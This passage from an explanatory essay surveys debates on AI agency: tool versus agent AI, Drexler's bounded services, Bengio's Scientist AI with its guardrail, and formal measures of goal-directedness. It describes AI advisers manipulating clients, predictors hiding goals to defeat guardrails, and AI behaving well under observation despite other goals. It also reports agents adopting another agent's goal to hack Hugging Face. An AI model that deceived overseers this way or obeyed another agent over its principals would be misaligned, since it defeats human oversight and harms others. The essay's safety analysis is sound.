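That protection works only if people recognise bad plans, and Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that they often wouldn't. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, scientists may be unable to confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. They could use a second AI to check, but then they would have to trust that AI.

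The most valuable plans may also be the hardest to check, because people could have thought of the easier ones themselves. One comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* warns that people who follow a big, complicated plan without understanding it could unknowingly take over the world.

Requiring the program to make its plans understandable creates a new problem, because it then selects explanations for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and close, and the patient gives up hope and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, even though the program only displayed text.

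Yudkowsky also doubted that the planning step was as simple as it sounded. Even Google Maps can't check every route, and a program for general problems would have to search very selectively. Researchers took about thirty years to find a method for solving any Rubik's Cube position in 20 moves or fewer. An AI that improved on results like this would have to do original research and write its own programs. The planning step, which Karnofsky's proposal keeps, could therefore contain much of what makes a superintelligence hard to control.

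Yudkowsky left open whether a tool might still be the best design. His objection is strongest when no person can evaluate the plan, and much weaker when an answer is hard to find but easy to test, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) allows for AI systems that act, including some that are agents, but gives each one a limited job. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. An AI that designs a bridge stops when it has delivered the design. Because it has no goal that extends twenty years ahead, it has no use for power that far in the future.

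Drexler expects a large collection of services to do everything a single superintelligent agent could do. He calls the collection *comprehensive AI services* because it includes the service of developing new services. Some systems would interpret what customers ask for, while others would build, test and monitor the products. AI research could then speed up enormously without any program that rewrites itself.

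Drexler's best example is translation. A translator benefits from knowing history, philosophy and engineering, and a superintelligent one might know all of them better than any expert, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler thinks that optimising such a system harder would narrow its behaviour, because developers who reward speed as well as quality penalise any computation that doesn't improve the translation. He writes that a well-optimised component has "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Bostrom argues for the danger of superintelligence partly from the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but the same claim implies that a superintelligent system could have a small and temporary goal.

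Drexler also proposes to discourage manipulative advice by scoring advice only on what would happen if the client followed it. Without this rule, an adviser that aims for the best result has a reason to make its advice persuasive. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to the client and rejecting it would be worth nothing. The client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an honest description and a 90 per cent chance of accepting an exaggerated one. An adviser that maximises the expected result scores 5 for honesty and 9 for exaggeration. Under Drexler's rule it scores 10 either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

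The rule removes the reward for manipulation but doesn't reward accuracy, so developers would have to train advisers separately to assess costs and risks well. Drexler concedes that competition could also undermine the arrangement. If companies succeed by selling the advisers that clients like best, the market will favour appealing advice even if nobody set out to build a manipulative adviser.

### Whether agents would displace tools

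Drexler sees little reason for anyone to build a self-improving agent with its own goals, since AI services can do the particular jobs customers want done. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools anyway, because they are more useful and more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument starts from what customers want. Drivers want to get to their destination without having to drive, not just good advice about a route. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the time as AI gets faster. If an AI plans a job in nine hours and a person checks the plan in one, the person accounts for a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the planning takes about five minutes, and the person accounts for more than 90 per cent of the time. However much faster the AI gets after that, the job will still take at least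 an hour unless the person is removed.

Branwen's best historical evidence comes from advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. A system administrator describes a similar progression in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Once a program answers some question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

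Branwen also argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. A system that can decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think gets more from the same resources. For example, a trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the sample that a trial of fixed size needs. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because when actions don't help, the agent can learn to do nothing but report.

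This half of the argument uses "agent" very broadly. A neural network that focuses on one part of a picture is making a choice in Branwen's sense, but that doesn't give it a long time horizon or a reason to seek power. Drexler's translator could make the same kind of choice. The proof also compares only performance, so it doesn't affect Grace's point about employers who cannot verify an agent's goals. Branwen gives good reasons to expect AI that acts and makes choices, but weaker ones to expect AI with open-ended goals.

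Drexler accepts that the economic argument holds for fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategy, where the stakes are higher and there is more time. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, and a leader could quickly pick one. Leaders could also approve swift responses in advance, as they do in planning for nuclear war. However, people with formal authority may have little real control. Branwen reports signs that operational pressure is turning the people who oversee US military drones into rubber stamps.

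Drexler does not think services would make dangerous agents impossible, either. He writes that there is "no bright line" between the two. Services would make such agents easier to build, and he thinks people will probably build them unless somebody actively prevents it. He hopes that by then superintelligent services would have made the world more secure and helped solve the problem of controlling agents.

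### Scientist AI

Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants powerful AI that has no preferences about what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as depending on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and the range of actions open to it. The paper's proposed *Scientist AI* would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to find hypotheses and plan experiments, and developers could use it to check an AI agent's proposed actions.

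"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that current training methods give AI unwanted goals. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for achieving things, and training on human writing teaches it to imitate people, who try to stay alive and sometimes lie. The Scientist AI it proposes would instead learn to explain why people write what they do.

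*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design in much more detail. Its method would first relabel the training data. If someone writes that a drug is safe, the data would record that this person wrote it, and the predictor would separately assign a probability to the drug being safe. The predictor would likewise treat a story about a robot that resists shutdown as evidence about what people write, not as an example to copy.

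The training would also have to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that developers may not reward or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Training must not reward the predictor for that success, though developers could add the failure to the data for a later training run as an ordinary observation. The predictor could still foresee the effects of its own forecasts, but training would never favour forecasts for making themselves come true.

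A further check, the *guardrail*, would apply when people use the predictor. It would compare the odds of harm with and without an answer from the system. If the predictor estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 without an answer and 1 in 1,000 with one, answering multiplies the odds by about ten. If that factor exceeds the operators' limit, the system would withhold the answer.

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor with a hidden goal could defeat it by understating the danger. To address this, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

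$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

All the predictors that training might start from are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because a major disaster would take many false estimates that fit together, and few predictors would make those by accident. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards progress towards disaster. Nobody has measured either number. Someone who believes that any very capable predictor will develop goals internally can accept the proof and still think C or R is large. The limit also covers only harms that need this sort of coordination, so it leaves out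 a disaster caused by an ordinary mistake.

The design is more precise than in 2025 but is not yet a working superhuman system. The 2026 paper says what relabelling data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### Putting the predictor inside an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it would be easy to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could keep asking it for the next step, as in Christiano's reply to Soares, and act on each answer. A short program could do both in that person's place.

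The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines agency arising almost by accident from a text predictor that has no goals or memory and can manage only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

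The owner in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay then describes what would happen if the owner did. Copies of the model write programs that call further copies, keep records of their results and shut down less organised branches, until the whole collection works as a self-improving agent. The model suggested building an agent because an agent is a very good way to get paperclips, not because it wanted one. The essay concludes that the danger comes from the strength of the answers, and that forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could suggest calling another model.

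A story can't show that a real model would do this. One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objects that it presents an intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimisation power are not independent on any reasonable definition. The essay itself says that its model is safer than an agent in one respect, since an agent that wanted the program to run would have made it harder for the owner to refuse. But the first step of the story is now routine. Coding agents run the code their models write, and users often choose them for that reason.

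Unlike the model in the story, a Scientist AI would estimate probabilities rather than play the part of a helpful assistant. However, another program could generate thousands of plans and use the Scientist AI to estimate which was most likely to succeed. That would be a powerful search for a way to reach the goal, even though the Scientist AI itself didn't prefer any outcome.

Bengio's group replies that any agency should be in software that people can read, with the predictor checking each action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch and a predictor that forecasts the likely consequences. The paper treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on what the agent can do. This is a reasonable way to use an honest predictor, but the proof covers only the predictor, and Bengio and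 colleagues leave the safety of agents built around it for other work.

### Catastrophe without an agent in the machine

Even if every AI remained a passive tool, people could use one to cause a catastrophe. A dictator already has goals, makes long-term plans and understands power, but lacks superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. A tool could supply that skill, and the rest of humanity might then lose control of its future as completely as if an AI had taken over.

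None of the three designs stops people from using AI dangerously. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could ask a Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon, and they want technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent this. Drexler likewise expects AI services to empower bad actors. Karnofsky thought security measures were the answer if people built unsafe agents in a race for power.

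The argument for catastrophe therefore requires the machine to have agency only for certain kinds of disaster, chiefly those that everyone involved wants to avoid. Misuse might become possible sooner, because the AI would need fewer abilities of its own, but governments have more experience dealing with misuse. They can restrict access, investigate suspects and threaten punishment, and one person can direct only a limited number of tools at once. Still, a tool without safeguards would be very useful to a dictator because it would never refuse an order, as soldiers and officials sometimes do.

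### What would show whether these systems can compete

Researchers could test the economic argument by using the same model in agents that work alone and in systems where people approve each important step. They could then compare the cost, speed, quality and number of harmful mistakes on long projects. The results would support Branwen if the agents' lead grew with every new model, even on strategic work, and Drexler if the agents led only in work where seconds matter. The history of chess favours Branwen, but chess has fixed rules and an undisputed goal, unlike most strategic decisions.

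Companies have built many agents, as Branwen expected, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because Drexler can count an agent as a service if it works on a task somebody gives it and then stops. It would be stronger evidence against him if customers paid more for agents that kept their own goals from one task to the next.

Testing Scientist AI requires building a version and comparing it with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing power. The hardest test would be in subjects such as politics, where most of the data consists of what people say. Bengio and colleagues accept that the ability to work out the truth from such data is an assumption that experiments have to confirm. Researchers could also split a dangerous plan into steps that look harmless separately, hide them among an agent's proposals, and measure how often the predictor detects the plan.

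A safe system might not have to match agents' capabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits to dangerous AI if they can get many of the benefits more safely. How much they had to give up would then matter a great deal. Governments might give up a tenth of the benefits for safety, but each would have a strong reason to cheat on an agreement that required them to give up nine-tenths.

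## The view that agency is a way of describing a system

Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio each want to leave some kind of agency out of AI, so they need a way to tell whether a system has it. According to one school of thought, the answer depends on which description of the system works best. On this view, calling something an agent means that people can predict it well by supposing that it has goals and acts on them.

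The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies for prediction in *True Believers* (1981). Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of nature, like a cook who knows what happens to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess player can predict this way that a computer won't take a knight if it would then lose a rook.

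Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. One objection is that the stance seems to work on everything. For example, a lectern behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way tells us nothing new, because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

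A harder objection is that we may need the stance only because we are bad at physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motion of particles, and he thinks they would still be missing something. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and someone who sees only particles won't notice what these have in common. Dennett then has a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after a phone call. They both hear a woman learn that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, and the human's success would look like magic to anyone who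 didn't know about beliefs and desires. So people can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

The stance also works to different degrees. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank just as well as the temperature of a room, so it hardly has beliefs about heat. As engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it fits fewer and fewer other jobs. It then makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about that room, though Dennett sees no single moment at which it becomes a real believer.

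### Goals as a shorter description

Yudkowsky turned the idea into a test in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Suppose you want to send somebody a record of what a system did, in as few bits as possible. Describing the system's goal and skill takes up part of the message, so it is worth including only if it shortens the rest by more bits than it uses.

For example, suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves each turn, of which only four are good. Recording a move from scratch takes 5 bits. If the reader already knows that the player wants to win and is good at it, recording which of the four good moves it chose takes only 2. Over 40 moves, that is 80 bits instead of 200. If describing the goal and the skill takes 60 bits, the whole message is 140 bits, which is still shorter than the message without that description. But over ten moves, the message with the description would take 80 bits and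 the one without it only 50. A short record may therefore not justify describing the player as having a goal, even when it has one.

Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that there is no better description of the system that leaves out goals. If a coin always comes up heads, you could say that it wants to land on heads, but it is simpler to say that it always lands on heads.

Fernandez (2019) applies this test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, counting a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as a maximiser of expected utility. The definition is meant to deal with the fact that any object maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the object actually does and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function perfectly, but it does not count as goal-directed,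 because a program that predicts it by printing "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the world, compares all the possible kinds of twitching and picks the best.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Fernandez points out that changing the language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The choice of language therefore matters little for a system with a long and complicated record, but it can matter more for a thermostat, because the whole description may be shorter than the translator.

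### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is a system that people describe by a rule from inputs to outputs. They describe an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve. Any system fits both descriptions, so the calculation asks which one makes its behaviour more probable:

1. Work out how probable the behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaging over many possible rules.
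2. Work out how probable it would be if the system were an agent, averaging over many possible goals and allowing for some mistakes.
3. Start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If D is the first probability and A is the second, the result is

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

This method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described either as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons or as a device that reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. Even with that limit, a device could follow any of about 280 trillion rules.

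In one test the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent description gave this path a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and the device description about 1 in 77 million. Both numbers are tiny because any exact path is unlikely, but the first is over 900 times the second, so the calculated probability that the triangle was an agent was 99.9 per cent. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would have been very unlikely to get there at all. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description was much more probable.

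Neither description predicted random movement well, but the calculation allows only those two, and it gave a 92 per cent probability that the system was a device. A high probability for either description therefore doesn't show that the description is a good one.

Changing the candidate descriptions can reverse the result. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one before it got there. If agents had to keep a single goal throughout, the device description fitted about a trillion times better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent description fitted the same path about 700 trillion times better. The result for an AI that builds a bridge and then demolishes it on request would presumably also depend on whether agents are allowed to change goals.

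A deeper problem with comparing goal-based descriptions with mechanistic ones is that a planner is itself a mechanism. If the list of possible devices includes every program, it includes programs that take a goal and work out how to reach it. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, no matter how long anyone observes it. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, which penalises devices that contain a planner.

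### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead of with a mechanism. Their measure works as follows:

1. Choose a possible goal, in the form of a utility function.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This model assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.
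3. Pick the level whose model best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

For a single choice between n options, the score in bits is

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \log_2 P(\text{action taken}) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}$$

where P is the probability that the best model gave to the action.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a small grid. There is cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse therefore gives a probability of 0.8 to a step towards the cheese and 0.2 to a step away. The average logarithm is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half, so its average is −1. The difference is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always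 went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that ignored the cheese would score 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two mice are 0.19 and 0.69.)

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, because knowing where the cheese is predicts its movements just as well. The measure shows how much a goal helps predict behaviour, but telling whether the system pursues or avoids that goal requires other information.

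This measure avoids a difficulty that arose in attempts to repair Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, because doubling every number in the utility function, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. It can be higher when there are more choices to observe, up to 10 bits for ten choices like the mouse's.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on programs that walked across a windy grid beside a cliff. As the programs made more random moves, their scores fell towards zero. The scores also fell when the target grew from one square to four, because more ways of walking would then reach it by luck. But when the researchers used whichever goal best predicted the programs' moves, the score stayed high. The programs always went to the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching only those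 squares predicted their moves better than their actual goal did. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour in a test may therefore differ from the one its designers gave it, and the two could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

According to one of their theorems, a system that can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Researchers can therefore find some sign of a distant goal without waiting years. But that sign doesn't prove the system has a distant goal, because a system that cares only about tomorrow may look the same.

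The measure compares a system only with random choice, so it drops Yudkowsky's second condition. If a game pays out on heads, a coin that always lands on heads scores 1 bit per toss, as much as the perfect mouse. The score also depends on what researchers choose to measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. If researchers overlook what the system is actually steering, the score may be much too low.

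The most serious limitation for the argument about catastrophe is that the score covers only situations in which researchers observed the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as AI grows more capable, because an AI with other goals may find it useful to behave well.

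### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Some researchers conclude that no measure of agency can be objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common definition, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions. If a person is holding a stick, for instance, the observer can include the stick within the boundary of the agent or leave it out. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be broken, or it could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame*, and they suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for picking the frame that predicts or explains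 best.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further by asking what exactly the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. These goals lead to the same predictions in a simple grid but different ones elsewhere. They also add a second mouse. If both mice want the cheese, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, including whether the other is bluffing, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

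Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would help. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. The result illustrates that networks with very different internals can do the same job. But the networks only sorted points into groups and didn't act on anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether researchers could find the goals of an AI agent. They would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, but accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings.

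Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject this approach in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is not a feature of the system. They also argue that behaviour is a poor guide to ability, since the best poker player at the table can lose because of bad cards. They propose an internal requirement instead: a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. A thermostat does not meet this requirement because its rules stay fixed.

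This requirement is easier to state without mentioning an observer, but it seems to identify something other than danger. A chess engine with fixed rules would apparently fail it but still beat nearly everybody. Similarly, an AI could carry out a harmful plan without changing any of its rules.

The dispute about objectivity may also matter less than it seems. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but a pedestrian only needs to know a car's speed relative to the road. Similarly, people who worry about AI can choose a frame that suits their purpose, by drawing a boundary around everything the AI controls and listing the outcomes they care about. Within that frame, it is a question of fact whether describing the AI as having goals predicts its behaviour well. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) suggests a stricter test along these lines, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a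 short program can interpret the system as having it.

Philosophers still disagree about what it would show if the intentional stance worked for AI systems. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if the stance is useful for explaining these systems, this is good evidence that they really are intentional agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that does not imply they are. The argument for catastrophe does not depend on the answer, because people have to deal with what the AI does in either case.

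### Whether agency is a natural kind

A *natural kind* is a category that reflects how the world itself divides up. "Weed" is not a natural kind, because it reflects what gardeners want. In 2026 a writer on an AI safety forum argued that agency is more like "weed" than like a natural kind. On this view, people are bundles of impulses, emotions and habits, and language models combine the tendencies of their training text with those of the characters they play. "Agent" is a useful summary of all this, but it may mislead when people extend it from humans to machines.

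The writer thinks agency could go on developing in many directions without ever approaching utility maximisation. They mainly criticise a habit of thought that can follow from treating agency as a natural kind. If utility maximisers are the real agents, then people and today's AI systems look like poor imitations, and it seems natural to expect AI to become a utility maximiser as it improves.

This could do harm in two ways. Researchers who expect goal-driven machines may fail to consider other kinds of AI. They may also help to produce such machines, because their writing ends up in AI training data and their assumptions influence how developers train AI systems. Imagining that a lump of uranium wants to explode might make its handlers more careful and has no effect on the uranium, but an AI could learn from what people write about it. Bengio's proposal to relabel training data is based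 on a similar concern.

One critic replied that a concept such as "species" can be useful to science without marking a sharp boundary, and that the writer hadn't explained what higher standard agency failed to meet. The writer had already agreed that agency is a very useful concept, so this disagreement is partly about words. Another critic said that the argument counted against utility maximisers but not against the broader idea of goal-driven systems. People can usefully predict an AI from its goals without assuming that it ranks every possible outcome.

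That broader idea is becoming more useful. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. An AI agent's goal does not always come from its operator. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site of the AI company Hugging Face, which they got from another AI agent.

A third reply was economic, much like Branwen's argument that agents will displace tools. It was that AI safety researchers don't get to decide whether anyone builds an AI that can run a business or trade shares by itself, so whatever agency is, they have to prepare for systems that pursue goals well. The writer answered that companies depend on loyalty, reputation and cooperation as well as incentives, and that people often guide institutions with vague missions and checks and balances rather than a single objective.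 The writer admitted to having no worked-out alternative for AI.

The economic reply gives a good reason to expect AI whose behaviour people can predict from its goals, but much less reason to expect a pure utility maximiser. It also doesn't address the worry about self-fulfilling predictions. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how large that effect is, though researchers could look for it by training similar models on text that describes AI in different ways.

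### From description to danger

If a system is an agent whenever describing it as having goals predicts its behaviour well, many things are agents. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose work Fernandez was discussing, pointed out that many of his relatives speak of their laptops as if they had goals, and that this may be their best model of a laptop. Yet they have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world.

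Shah thinks the phrase "we predict it best by assuming a goal" can mean two things. It can mean that we know so little about a system that assuming a goal gives our best predictions, even though they are poor. Or it can mean that assuming the goal gives precise and accurate predictions in new situations. Only the second supports an argument for catastrophe, because not knowing what a superintelligence would do is no reason to conclude that it would gather power.

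The reply in the discussion was that the definition is meant to include harmless things. A mouse is an agent on this account, though mice aren't considered dangerous. A system is more dangerous the more optimisation power it has under the best description of it as an optimiser. This answers the laptop example, because even someone who thinks the laptop wants to frustrate them doesn't expect it to overcome much resistance. But the reply makes danger depend on optimisation power, which is difficult to compare between different kinds of system. If we know that an AI pursues goals, we know what sort of prediction to make about it, but we need other evidence to judge whether it is dangerous.

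Another reader doubted that the definition would help anyone judge a proposed AI. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of the AI, someone has to work out what the AI would do and compare that with what a maximiser would do. But anyone who can do the first step can check directly whether the AI would deceive people. This objection holds for an AI that exists only on paper. With a working system, people can observe it in safe, low-stakes situations, infer a goal, and use the goal to predict what it would do in dangerous, high-stakes ones. The prediction is reliable only if the goal stays the same, and a score from ordinary situations cannot show that it will.

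*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety, accepts that a system stops looking like an agent to people once they can predict it better from its workings than by treating it as an agent. An AI could therefore become less of an agent because somebody invented a better instrument for examining it, even though its behaviour had not changed, which looks like a defect in the view.

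This view makes sense for safety purposes, because talk of goals is most useful when people can predict a system's result better than its steps, as with Stockfish. If a system like that acts in the wider world, it is hard to stop, since nobody knows which step to block. Engineers who could foresee every step in time, and still had the power to act, would have a much better chance of intervening.

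## The objection that weak agency is mistaken for strong agency

People who make the case for catastrophe give several reasons to expect goal-directed AI: customers will pay for it, training may produce it by accident, and an agent whose preferences conflict has a reason to sort them out. They then argue that almost any goal would be deadly in a powerful enough system. Grace objects that these reasons may favour a weaker sort of goal-directedness than the deadly sort. A weakly goal-directed system may pass up most of its chances to pursue a goal, even though people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having that goal.

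The deadly kind of agency is close to utility maximisation. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but painting and cutting take energy. If each person wants every resource that would help, they will compete for all the energy there is. Grace notes that even a perfect maximiser need not behave like this if its utility function is easy to satisfy or covers only the near future.

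### Patchy pursuit of goals

Grace uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising utility. Since no physical system can maximise utility exactly, people are pseudo-agents too. A *weak* pseudo-agent behaves less like a maximiser than a person does, but still makes some outcome much more likely.

Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough of them, the robot could keep a house tidy, but it wouldn't discover strange new ways to tidy because nothing in it searches for them. It might also be useless in a different house. It has no tendency to become more consistent, unless some of its reflexes happen to make it examine and alter itself.

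The robot shows that a useful system could stay weakly agentic indefinitely. But it is a poor model of today's coding agents, which try another approach when the first one fails. Grace guessed in 2022 that training mostly produced something like the robot, but added that the worry was about later systems.

Grace sees market incentives both for and against building maximisers. A customer who can hand over an objective doesn't have to work out a strategy, and a maximiser would be best at doing that work for them. But few customers can state exactly what they want, and a system that pursues the stated objective at every opportunity will give them unwelcome surprises. If maximisers are as dangerous as the argument for catastrophe implies, milder versions of the same trouble should put customers off before anyone builds one. Grace thinks the market would still settle on more agency than is good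 for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customers. This prediction is reasonable if the trouble grows gradually and customers can see it, but not if agents hide their goals.

Grace imagines a world in which she is right and AI systems trade shares, direct traffic, and try to win an election for the Democratic Party or make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system forecasts and plans, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. Nobody can easily tell what any system's utility function is, and the systems rarely do anything shocking.

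Grace adds that the pressure towards goal-directedness is limited, so it may not make systems goal-directed enough to be dangerous. As an example, she imagines that most customers want systems that turn one thing into another, such as image generators, and that companies can easily build AI that isn't agentic.

The demand for agents since 2022 counts against this second picture. The Walmart picture has held up better, since most AI agents do the job somebody gives them and few seem to maximise anything. But there have been shocks, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that take up another agent's goal are hardly consistent maximisers, so the attack fits Grace's description of weaker systems. It also shows that such systems can do damage.

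### The money pump

Grace's distinction would matter much less if weakly agentic systems tended to become strongly agentic. The main theoretical reason to expect this comes from *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that an agent with incoherent preferences will do badly by its own standards. In decision theory, an agent's preferences are coherent if they fit together like those of a utility maximiser.

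Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to get the option it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent has A again but is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This is called a *money pump*. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky repeats a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

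The agent can stop its losses by ranking the three options in any order. Yudkowsky similarly points out that avoiding circular preferences among pizza toppings isn't enough to work out which one tastes best.

An order is still much less than a utility function. To get from one to the other, people usually turn to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome some probability. An agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions:

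- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, as long as the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.
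- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but will keep B when C is likely enough.

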